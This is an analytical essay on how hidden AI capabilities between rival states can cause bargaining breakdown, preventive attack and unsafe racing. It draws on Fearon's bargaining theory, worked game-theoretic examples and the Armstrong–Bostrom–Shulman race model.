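# Private information about AI capabilities and bargaining breakdown between rival states

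## What rival states cannot see about each other's AI

In the study of conflict between states, private information is something one state knows about itself that its rival does not. In AI competition, the obvious example is how capable a state's best unreleased system is. This matters because AI could become transformative, meaning powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some people expect the first country to develop such a system to attain global dominance. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

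A war over that prize would badly hurt both sides, and so would a race in which both skipped safety tests to finish first. Both governments can see this in advance, so there ought to be some division of the gains that each would prefer to war or a race. The leader (the state ahead in AI) might keep its lead but give up some of the income or access, and the laggard (the state behind) might hold back from sabotage and from racing. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) examined why states go to war when such bargains exist, and found two main explanations that survive scrutiny: states hide what they can do and have reasons to mislead each other about it, or they cannot bind themselves to keep the bargain. Either problem can cause a bargaining breakdown, the failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred to the conflict or race that follows.

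### What a state can hide

"Capability" covers several facts, and a state may show some while hiding others. One is what its best systems can do today, for instance in cyberattack, weapons design or AI research. Another is how soon it will have transformative AI. A state with unremarkable public products and a promising new training method may be closer to that point than it appears.

The time left is only partly a secret, though, because the developers do not know it either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND, contains very different forecasts for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Miles Brundage expected a version confined to computer tasks by the end of 2027, Karl Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s, and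 Sarah Kreps thought it could take 15 to 30 years. None of them needed secret information to make these forecasts. Fearon distinguishes this kind of honest disagreement from private information. Sharing secret information resolves disagreements that come from secrecy, but it may do little when people disagree because the question is hard.

A state also knows more than its rival about its own willingness to fight. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, yet they think either might risk nuclear war to avoid a decisive disadvantage. An outsider cannot easily tell at what point between these two cases a state would become willing to fight.

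A state also cannot be sure what its rival is trying to do with AI, or what the rival would do with an advantage. Observers disagree even about what China is trying to do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could start one. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, raises the possibility that Beijing would be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy the result and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories but would have little reason to attack them.

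The last kind of private information is about safety. A state may know, or think it knows, how reliably its developers control their systems and how many tests they have skipped. Its rival has a direct interest in knowing this too, because the effects of a serious accident would spread across borders.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but progress in AI sits largely in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters (Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues). Developers can copy code, conceal it or show it selectively. Private companies also do much of the leading work, so a government may be unsure of its own country's position as well as its rival's. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a field that went from very open to much more secretive within several years, and urges governments to form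 a technically informed view independent of the companies' lobbying.

AI companies' best models are often not for sale. To examine such models as an outside evaluator, METR had to obtain access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). A foreign ministry has no such access. Even if it had a rival's model, it could not be sure what the model can do, because Rendall and colleagues judge present methods of assessing AI to be imprecise and often inaccurate.

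Rivals may still be able to see some of each other's AI progress. Kreps lists published test results and the traces left by large computing clusters, such as their electricity use, among the indicators a rival could follow. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies profit from publicising them. Judging by public benchmarks, they saw China and the United States converging in 2025. But they concede that an open commercial front could conceal military work. That seems important, because a released model helps a rival estimate the minimum a state can do, but not the maximum.

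### A race in miniature

Most research on these questions uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the options open to each, what each knows, and a payoff for every combination of choices.

A leader and a laggard each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between careful and rushed development. Winning safely is worth 100 points and losing to a safe winner is worth 20. If the winner rushed, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Suppose first that the laggard is close behind. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time; if only one rushes, it wins for certain. The average payoffs, with the leader's given first, are then:

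| | Laggard is careful | Laggard rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is careful | 60, 60 | 14, 70 |
| Leader rushes | 70, 14 | 42, 42 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both players to rush. The leader scores more by rushing whether the laggard is careful (70 points against 60) or rushes (42 against 14), and the laggard also scores more by rushing whatever the leader does. They end with 42 points each, when they would have scored 60 each if both had been careful.

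Now suppose the laggard is too far behind to win, whatever it does. The leader does best by being careful, which gives it 100 points and the laggard 20. If the leader rushed, it would get 70 and the laggard 14.

Suppose only the laggard knows whether it is close or far behind. "Close" and "far" are then the laggard's possible types, a type being the hidden fact about a player. The leader's prior belief is the probability it assigns to each type before it learns anything more. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the laggard is close. A close laggard will rush whatever the leader does, so the leader averages 48.4 points if it takes care and 53.2 if it rushes, and it therefore rushes. It would do so at any probability above about 52 percent. If the laggard is in fact far behind, the leader ends up with 30 fewer points, and the laggard with 6 fewer, than if the leader had known.

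A laggard cannot credibly tell the leader that it is far behind. A far laggard would like to announce this, but so would a close one, because it gets 70 points instead of 42 if the leader believes it and takes care. The leader should therefore ignore the announcement. Such an announcement is cheap talk, meaning a claim that the speaker gives up nothing by making and that nobody can check.

A costly signal is more informative because it is an action that a state of another type would not find worthwhile. Suppose the laggard could dismantle the computing cluster it would need to win. A laggard that is far behind might lose 3 points by doing so and gain 6, since the leader can then be careful. A laggard that is close behind would give up its chance of victory and finish with at most 20 points when it could have had 42, so it keeps the cluster. The leader can therefore tell how far behind the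 laggard is by whether it dismantles the cluster.

Verifiable disclosure means giving the other side evidence about one's capability that it can check, such as a supervised test of a model. Strength is probably easier to prove this way than weakness. A state can show that its model is able to perform a task by running it in front of witnesses, but failing the test doesn't prove that the state lacks the capability, because it may be withholding a better model.

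In the example, one state's position is common knowledge and the other's is not. The formal literature on AI races usually compares three simpler information structures, or arrangements of who knows what and when. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call them unknown, private and public. In the unknown case no state knows any capability, even its own; in the private case each state knows only its own; and in the public case each state knows both. In all three, each state's capability is drawn independently from the same range, with every value equally likely. Both states know this range, which is their shared prior belief. Emery-Xu and colleagues intend the unknown case as an extreme, since they think real states would have at least some idea of how to build the technology.

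The three-way comparison goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes that model and explains that the unknown and public cases call for the ordinary equilibrium defined above (a Nash equilibrium). The private case needs a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every player does the best it can given its beliefs about the types it may be facing.

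### Hidden facts and broken promises

In the table, the leader knows that the laggard is close and neither hides anything, yet both still rush. They could promise each other to be careful, but each would gain 10 points by breaking the promise while the other kept it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party will have both the power and the motive to break it, even if there are no secrets. More information about capability would not help these two states, which need some way to penalize a broken promise.

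Transformative AI could create a severe commitment problem. A leader might sincerely offer half the gains in return for being left alone, but once it had the decisive technology, no one could force it to keep that promise. A laggard that expects to be powerless later therefore has a reason to act now, however well informed it is. Fearon classes preventive war between rational states as a commitment problem for this reason.

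Private information can cause bargaining to fail because a state that does not know what its rival would accept has to guess. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that a tougher demand gains more if the rival accepts it but is more likely to be refused. Sometimes the two states make incompatible demands even though both would have accepted some other deal. In principle, this failure disappears once the private information is revealed.

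Secrecy about AI progress can give rivals a motive to break a promise that both would otherwise have kept. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can sometimes hold back because it can see a cheater pull ahead and respond. When the firms' internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, a cheater can build a larger lead before the other reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. Removing the secrecy helps in that case, but it does much less for a laggard that fears what the leader will do after winning.

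### Three harms

Rivals who fail to agree can suffer in three distinct ways, and hidden information affects each differently.

A developer who rushes may neglect safety and cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues model such a disaster as hurting all states equally, whoever caused it. They also observe that governments control this risk far more directly than the risk of war, since a state can always choose to work more slowly.

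A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, includes missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers among the possible means. He argues that stability depends less on the real pace of AI than on what leaders believe about it. If that is right, a state that exaggerates its progress to win respect could provoke an attack that its true position would not have.

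The remaining harm is that the two states may fail to reach a sharing deal, in which the leader gives technology, access or income and the laggard holds back from racing or attacking. *The IAEA Solution*, a formal model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, shows that such a deal can sometimes enforce itself. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, it works only for some sizes of the capability gap between leader and laggard. States that misjudge the gap may then pass up a deal that would have held, or sign one that will not.

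A single disclosure can reduce one of these harms and increase another. If a laggard proves it is only weeks behind, the leader may make it a serious offer, but may also cut its remaining safety tests or start to consider the laggard's data centres as targets. Disclosure can either raise or lower the risk of accidents. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win.

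Mueller notes that if the leader shares technology and is transparent about developing it, this may calm a rival's suspicions but will also tend to improve the rival's ability to attack. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even in joint work on safety, some projects would require a state to disclose sensitive information to its rival, and that the results could advance the rival's capabilities.

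Researchers disagree about how much an inspection would have to expose. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, believe that civilian and military AI are so entangled that inspectors could not check one without learning secrets about the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because states could train their largest models away from the computers that run military AI. Much depends on whether states would design their facilities for inspection before they had agreed to any inspections. A call for transparency therefore has to specify which fact a state should reveal, and to whom.

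### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the research consists of formal models. A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and identify the assumption on which the conclusion depends, which is often more useful than the conclusion itself. In the small race above, for example, the result depends on whether the leader's prior belief is above or below 52 percent. Models cannot establish that governments reason this way or what they actually believe.

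Experiments put people into a simplified version of the situation and change one thing at a time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development and varied the maximum risk across three treatments, to test whether people respond mainly to the risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. It found that falling behind drove participants toward unsafe development. The same method can test the effects of private information, because the experimenter controls what each participant knows. But individuals in a laboratory may not behave like a government with advisers, intelligence agencies and a nuclear arsenal.

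Wargames, in which players act as states or companies, come closer to that setting. They are useful for finding moves that no modeller had thought of, but they are poor evidence of how often anything would happen, because the organisers write the scenario and rarely run a game enough times to count outcomes.

Historical cases involve real leaders and real stakes. They can show that a government misjudged a hidden capability and acted on the mistake, but the records are incomplete and no earlier technology closely resembles AI. Statistical studies of many cases guard against choosing only convenient examples, but their measures are crude. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that studies of whether arms races lead to war give mixed results that depend on the type of race.

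The only direct evidence about AI itself comes from observing the present competition. Such observation can show what outsiders can learn today about chips, data centres and released models. It shows much less about what leaders in Washington and Beijing privately believe, which is what matters in Mueller's argument.

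## How hidden capability can make bargaining fail

Fearon used a simple model to work out when rivals should prefer a deal to war, and much of the later work on bargaining between states extends or challenges that model.

### The deals that both sides prefer

In the model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and x is A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, so the expected value of war is p − c_A for A and 1 − p − c_B for B. A prefers a settlement to war if x is above p − c_A, and B prefers one if x is below p + c_B. The settlements between those limits form the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the war, so a range exists whenever fighting is costly.

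Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an equal chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The cost of war is measured relative to how much a state values the prize, so a state that cares intensely about the prize has a low cost of war even if it expects heavy losses.

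The argument assumes that a true probability of victory exists, that leaders do not enjoy gambling, and that the prize is divisible. Divisibility may look doubtful for transformative AI, since only one state can be the first to build it. Fearon answers that states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, and could in principle take turns or draw lots. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a more general answer. A war over something indivisible is in effect a lottery that harms both sides, so both would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no fighting. They don't hold one because the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, which is a commitment problem.

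States may also fail to find the range because they disagree about p. If each player in the $100 example is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would not disagree, so each must know something that the other does not. But then each should realise that its own estimate is unreliable, and both would gain from sharing what they know. Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain a war between rational states, because something must also keep them from telling each other the truth.

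### The leader's gamble

Suppose a leader and a laggard are bargaining over a prize worth 1, which might be the income and influence that come with transformative AI. Conflict here means anything that wastes part of the prize, such as a military attack, sabotage or an all-out race, and it lowers each state's payoff by 0.1. The laggard knows whether it is close to transformative AI or far from it, but the leader does not. A close laggard would win a conflict with probability 0.5, so it accepts any share of at least 0.4. A far laggard would win with probability 0.2, so it accepts any share of at least 0.1.

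If the leader knew whether the laggard was close or far, the two states could find a deal that both preferred to conflict in either case. The bargaining range is 0.4 to 0.6 of the prize for a close laggard and 0.1 to 0.3 for a far one. These ranges do not overlap, so no single division is better than conflict for both states in both cases.

The leader makes one offer, and a refusal means conflict. Only two offers are worth considering, because anything between 0.1 and 0.4 costs more than 0.1 without winning over a close laggard. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

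| | Laggard is close | Laggard is far |
|---|---|---|
| Leader offers 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Leader offers 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 (conflict) | 0.9, 0.1 |

Let q be the probability that the laggard is close. Offering 0.4 always brings peace and leaves the leader with 0.6. Offering 0.1 leads to conflict with probability q, in which case the leader gets 0.4. Otherwise the leader gets 0.9, so its average is 0.9 − 0.5q. This is better than 0.6 whenever q is below 0.6, so the leader then makes the low offer. At q = 0.5, for instance, the low offer gives the leader an average of 0.65, and half of all negotiations end in conflict.

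The leader's low offer is a calculated risk. The leader knows the offer may lead to a conflict that both states would regret, but makes it because a laggard that is far behind would settle for much less than one that is close. Fearon proves a more general version, in which the other side's cost of fighting can take any value in a continuous range. If the state making the demand has a low enough cost of fighting itself, its best demand always carries some chance of war.

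The 0.6 threshold is the gap in strength between the two types (0.3) divided by the sum of that gap and the combined cost of conflict (0.2). If a far laggard had a 0.45 chance of winning, the gap would shrink to 0.05 and the threshold to 0.2. The leader would then gamble only if it were more than 80 percent sure that the laggard was far behind. A rough estimate of a rival's position may therefore be enough to keep the peace. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds a similar pattern in a model of a government that divides resources with an armed group of uncertain strength. The government chooses divisions that guarantee peace when uncertainty is low, but is willing to risk war when uncertainty is high.

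The leader is also more cautious when conflict is more damaging. If conflict reduced each state's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the leader would gamble only when q was below about 0.43.

### Why the laggard cannot simply say that it is close

A close laggard could try to prevent the low offer by announcing its type. If the leader believed such announcements, it would offer 0.4 to any laggard that claimed to be close and 0.1 to any that admitted to being far. A far laggard would then gain 0.3 by lying. Both types would make the same claim, so it tells the leader nothing and the leader goes back to its original calculation. (In the earlier race example the temptation ran the other way, and a close laggard wanted to pass for a far one.)

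Fearon shows that any announcement leaves the risk of war unchanged if making it does not itself affect either state's payoff. The result assumes that the state making the demand does not choose between demands at random. That state then makes the same demand whatever the other state announces.

He finds the same problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have had reason to give such a warning even if it had meant to back down.

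Fearon's example of hidden strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew far more than the Russians did about how much the Japanese army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia made no real concessions because it did not believe Japan would dare to fight. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army, and convincing them by explaining the war plan would have weakened the plan.

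Costly signals are more convincing. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon. These actions do not remove the danger of war, and some increase it. Mobilisation is informative partly because it creates a real risk of war that an irresolute state would be less willing to run. In some cases states may fight to reveal information. A rising state, for example, may seek a conflict to show that it is stronger than others realise.

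In the close/far example, however, a close laggard has no reason to send a costly signal that it is close. It gets 0.4 whether the leader believes it and offers 0.4, or disbelieves it and provokes a conflict. This odd result arises because the leader makes a single final offer, which lets it keep everything saved by avoiding conflict. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that costless demands can carry information when both sides share those savings. A higher demand then makes a state look more resolved, but even a credible one does not guarantee a favourable outcome.

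A numerical example shows why that uncertainty matters. Suppose states split the savings from peace equally, so that the leader gives 0.5 to a laggard it believes is close and 0.2 to one it believes is far behind. Suppose also that a laggard claiming to be close gets a settlement only one time in four, and otherwise there is conflict. A far laggard would average 0.2 by making the claim, no more than it gets by telling the truth. A close laggard would average 0.425, slightly more than the 0.4 it gets from conflict. The leader can now believe the claim, because only a close laggard gains by making it, but three out of four negotiations with a close laggard end in conflict.

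### Whether another procedure could guarantee peace

Bargaining may fail because of how the states negotiate. They could instead take turns making offers, exchange messages first or bring in a mediator. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) look for results that hold under every such procedure, as long as either state can reject a settlement and fight.

Fey and Ramsay rely on the revelation principle, a result from economics. For any negotiating procedure, one can imagine a mediator who privately asks each state for its type and then announces the outcome the procedure would have produced for those types. If the states' choices under the original procedure formed an equilibrium, each state does best by answering truthfully. So Fey and Ramsay need to check only procedures in which states report their types and have no reason to lie. If none of these always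 ends in peace, no other procedure does either.

A bargaining procedure that always ends in peace has to give a state the same settlement on average, whatever its private strength or resolve. If laggards close behind the leader got more than those far behind, the far ones would pretend to be close, and without a risk of war, nothing would deter them. A state can therefore profit from private strength or resolve only if there is some risk of conflict.

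Whether peace can be guaranteed depends on what the states are uncertain about. Suppose everyone knows that a different laggard would win with a chance of 0.5, but the leader does not know whether conflict would cost the laggard 0.1 or 0.4. The least this laggard would accept is again either 0.4 or 0.1, so a leader with one offer faces the same gamble as before. But an arbitrator could prevent conflict by proposing an equal split as the only alternative to it. The leader would accept 0.5 because it expects only 0.4 from fighting either type. Fey and Ramsay show that when only costs are uncertain, some procedure can always guarantee peace, because each side can receive a share equal to its known chance of winning.

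Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with because the laggard's secret also determines how well the leader would do in a conflict. With the original laggard, a settlement must offer both types 0.4 to guarantee peace, which leaves the leader with 0.6. The leader would get 0.4 from conflict with a close laggard and 0.7 from conflict with a far one, so if the laggard is close with probability q, the leader expects 0.7 − 0.3q. When q is below one third, this is more than 0.6 and the leader rejects the settlement. No mediator, sequence of offers or exchange of messages can then guarantee peace.

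Fey and Ramsay's general test adds together the chances of victory that the strongest type of each state would expect on average. At least one procedure can rule out war if and only if this sum is no more than 1 plus the combined cost of war.

This separates two situations that look alike in the one-offer version. When q is between one third and 0.6, the leader gambles if it controls the offer, but an arbitrator's fixed proposal would keep the peace, so changing the procedure solves the problem. When q is below one third, changing the procedure is not enough, and the states need more information, a higher cost of conflict or money from outside. Fey and Ramsay calculate how large such a subsidy would have to be. With q at 0.2, a third party would have to add 0.04 to the prize to raise the leader's payoff from 0.6 to the 0.64 it expects from conflict.

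Under this test, it may be impossible to guarantee peace between AI rivals if they can sabotage each other at little combined cost. In the example, some procedure could guarantee peace at every value of q if the combined cost were 0.3 or more. The cost of a nuclear war would easily exceed that, but the cost of a deniable cyberattack might not.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that general advances in AI may not prevent bargaining failures, because these failures arise from the parties' incentives to keep information private, not from a lack of ability.

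### States that choose to be uncertain

So far we have taken the laggard's private knowledge of its type as given. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study how such private information arises. In their models, two states begin with no private information. They invest in military capacity, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about how much they have invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

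Extending the close/far example shows how this might happen. Suppose every laggard starts far behind but can secretly spend 0.2 on research that makes it close. If the leader expects the laggard to invest, it offers 0.4, and the laggard does better by skipping the research and accepting the offer. If the leader expects no investment, it offers 0.1, and the laggard does better by investing and fighting, which leaves it with 0.2 after paying for the research. Neither expectation is therefore stable, and in the only equilibrium the laggard invests 60 percent of the time and the leader offers 0.4 one-third of the time. Conflict breaks out when a laggard that has invested receives the low offer, which happens 40 percent of the time.

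If the leader could see the research, the laggard would invest, the leader would offer 0.4 and there would be no conflict. But with or without secrecy, the leader gets 0.6 on average and the laggard 0.2, because what the laggard sometimes saves on research under secrecy makes up for what conflict destroys. In this example, neither state has a selfish reason to give up the secrecy that causes the conflict.

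Meirowitz and Sartori suggest that their argument explains why states spend so much on keeping military secrets and why they often disagree about the balance of capabilities. For AI, it implies that a one-time exchange of information would not permanently remove uncertainty about capabilities, because a state that disclosed everything could still have a reason to start a hidden project later.

### How much private information explains

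A laggard's refusal of an offer reveals little about whether it is close, unless holding out is harmful or dangerous enough to deter a far laggard. Suppose the leader offers 0.1 and the laggard refuses. If the leader took this as evidence that the laggard is close, it would want to raise its offer to 0.4, since peace would give it 0.6 and conflict only 0.4. A far laggard can foresee this, so it will refuse as well.

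Fighting seems to reveal more than talking. Powell cites a later observation by Fearon that after a few years of civil war, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's capabilities and resolve. If hidden information were what prevented a settlement, the two sides should then be able to reach one. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. This objection to the hidden-information explanation is weaker for wars between states, which are usually much shorter, averaging about 15 months. It also concerns why wars continue, so private information could still explain why many of them start.

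Powell's other objection concerns the start of wars. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants will always prefer to grant it, however large the concession, because peace leaves more to divide. He thinks this gives a strange account of the 1930s. At first, Britain and France were uncertain about Hitler's aims and made ever larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more, Britain became convinced that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give, so better information brought the war closer.

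Powell argues that uncertainty alone did not make Britain prefer war to a settlement in the 1930s, and he looks for the missing cause in commitment problems. He shows that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and wars over strategic territory can all arise from large, rapid shifts in power, which make a rising state's promises hard to believe.

When states care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the coming rise in one state's chance of victory. When this holds, the other state prefers to attack now. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, any shift of more than 25 percentage points meets this condition. A laggard that expected its chance of winning to fall from 50 to 20 percent would therefore attack, even if both states could see everything about each other's AI.

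Fearon adds that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A state that is behind in AI could therefore have a reason to strike the leader even if it believed the leader would never use force against it.

Fearon himself questions how often hidden strength matters. If it often did, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear example in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that disagreements about power may come more from the difficulty of predicting wars than from military secrets. This weakens the case for applying Fey and Ramsay's harder result to real governments. AI could be an exception, because one side knows much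 more than the other about an unreleased model, but nobody has shown that leaders would reason about AI differently.

Higher stakes can also make uncertainty less dangerous. PoliSciData's *High Stakes Can Reduce War Risk* summarises a 2021 article by Iris Malone and William Spaniel on states that do not know their opponents' material costs of fighting. When the opponent values the prize highly, differences in those costs have less effect on what it will accept, so a state gains less from gambling on a low offer. In the earlier example, the laggard's cost of conflict was either 0.1 or 0.4. If it valued the prize twice as much, its costs relative to the prize would halve. It would then demand 0.45 instead of 0.4 if its cost was low, and 0.3 instead of 0.1 if its cost was high. The leader would gamble only when q was below 0.5, rather than 0.6. However, this result concerns hidden costs and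 may not carry over to hidden capability.

Private information is also far more common than war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Even a correct theory based on private information would give only the probability of war. In the close/far example, the leader makes the same low offer every time, and whether conflict follows depends on a fact it cannot see.

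### Applying the two causes to AI

Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Delaney expects private information to become a bigger problem as developers keep their best models in-house for longer, although well-placed spies could offset much of this.

Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious. In Delaney's view, a country that builds superintelligence alone would be more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that no other state or group of states could constrain it. No one could then make it keep its earlier treaties, so its rivals have a reason to attack before it gains that lead. Delaney thinks more openness about capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but admits it could also alarm a rival into attacking.

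This argument depends heavily on the 50 percent estimate. A reader who had also studied the question replied to Delaney with a figure below 10 percent, because even superintelligence would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal reliably. Another expected advanced AI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread gradually. If they are right, Powell's large and rapid shift may never happen, or rivals may not foresee it, and hidden capability would explain a larger share of any conflict that occurred.

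Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. They think an attack would be especially likely if the laggard could see that its rival's leading systems were improving themselves very quickly.

The two causes can also combine. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva describes a model by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro that draws on the Iraq War of 2003. In the model, a state invests in weapons that improve its chance of victory only after a delay. Its rival has to decide whether to attack before the weapons are ready, without knowing whether the programme exists. The coming shift in power gives the rival a reason to attack, but because it is uncertain, it may attack a state that has no programme.

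A leader may also have private information about what it would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and knows whether it would use it to violate its rival's sovereignty. The state can send a signal before the rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. In this model, the rival's fear that the leader will break its promises comes partly from a lack of information, so a convincing signal of restraint could reduce it. However, the signal would have to remain true after the leader had won, when the government that sent it might no longer be in power.

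## Race models and the effect of knowing a rival's capability

Hidden capability causes harm in the bargaining models by making a deal harder to reach, but race models include no bargaining. In a race model, each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed, one of them wins, and the modeller calculates how likely the winner is to cause a disaster. These models are therefore about accidents and have little bearing on preventive attacks or failed talks about sharing.

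The first AI race model to compare information structures seemed to show that a state becomes more reckless rather than less when it can see how far its rival has got, but the model's own formulas support a more complicated answer.

### A race in which the higher score always wins

The model of Armstrong and colleagues has n teams, which could be states or companies. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

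A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Giving up all precautions adds only 1 point to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters relative to recklessness. If μ is 10, most rivals are too far apart in capability for skipping precautions to change their order. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake a fully careful leader by taking no precautions.

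Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the team gains es if it wins instead of losing. Its expected gain is therefore εes/μ. But the team is also less safe in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, all teams choose complete safety.

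Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. With two teams, a team at x wins with probability x/μ, so lowering its safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by εx/μ. But the cut in safety also lets it overtake some rivals slightly stronger than itself. Those rivals choose more safety, which lowers their scores, so the cut overtakes more of them than it otherwise would. If safety rises by s′ for each unit of capability, the cut overtakes a band of rivals ε/(1 − s′) wide, and the gain is εes/((1 − s′)μ). The gain equals the loss when s = x/(1 + e). With n teams the formula becomes x/(1 + e(n − 1)). Stronger teams are more careful because they are more likely to win and so have more to lose from a disaster.

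Finally, suppose every team knows every capability, and let Δ be the gap between the top two. To beat the top team's score, the second team must set its safety below s − Δ, where s is the top team's safety. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the top team win is worth (1 − e)s. It holds back when (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, or equivalently, when s is at most Δ/e. The top team chooses exactly Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e, because any less safety would add risk without improving its chance of winning, and any more would lead the second team to overtake it.

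Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk of disaster. For two teams, the formulas simplify to:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(2e) | 1 − μ/(2e), or zero if μ is at least 2e |
| Their own capability | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)), or (1 + e)²/(3μ²) if μ is at least 1 + e |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(3e), or e/μ − e²/(3μ²) if μ is at least e |

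### When openness is safer than secrecy

The abstract of the paper states without qualification that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The formulas give a mixed picture:

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
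| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The first row fits the abstract, but the second contradicts it, because in that row two teams that know each other's strength are safer than two teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper, where they say it occurs when μ and enmity are both low.

In the second row, a team with private information can never be sure that it is far enough ahead to choose full safety. Even a team with the maximum capability of 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.67, and a team at 0.3 chooses 0.2. If capabilities are public, a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead can choose full safety, and leads that large occur in a quarter of races. The danger is concentrated in close races. When the gap is below 0.1, as it is in 19 percent of races, the risk of disaster is above 80 percent.

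Private information is most dangerous when every team is weak, because only a weak winner takes large risks. If capabilities are public, the danger is greatest when the top two teams are close, however strong they are. With two teams, the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ. Secrecy is therefore safer when μ is large, meaning that capability matters a great deal.

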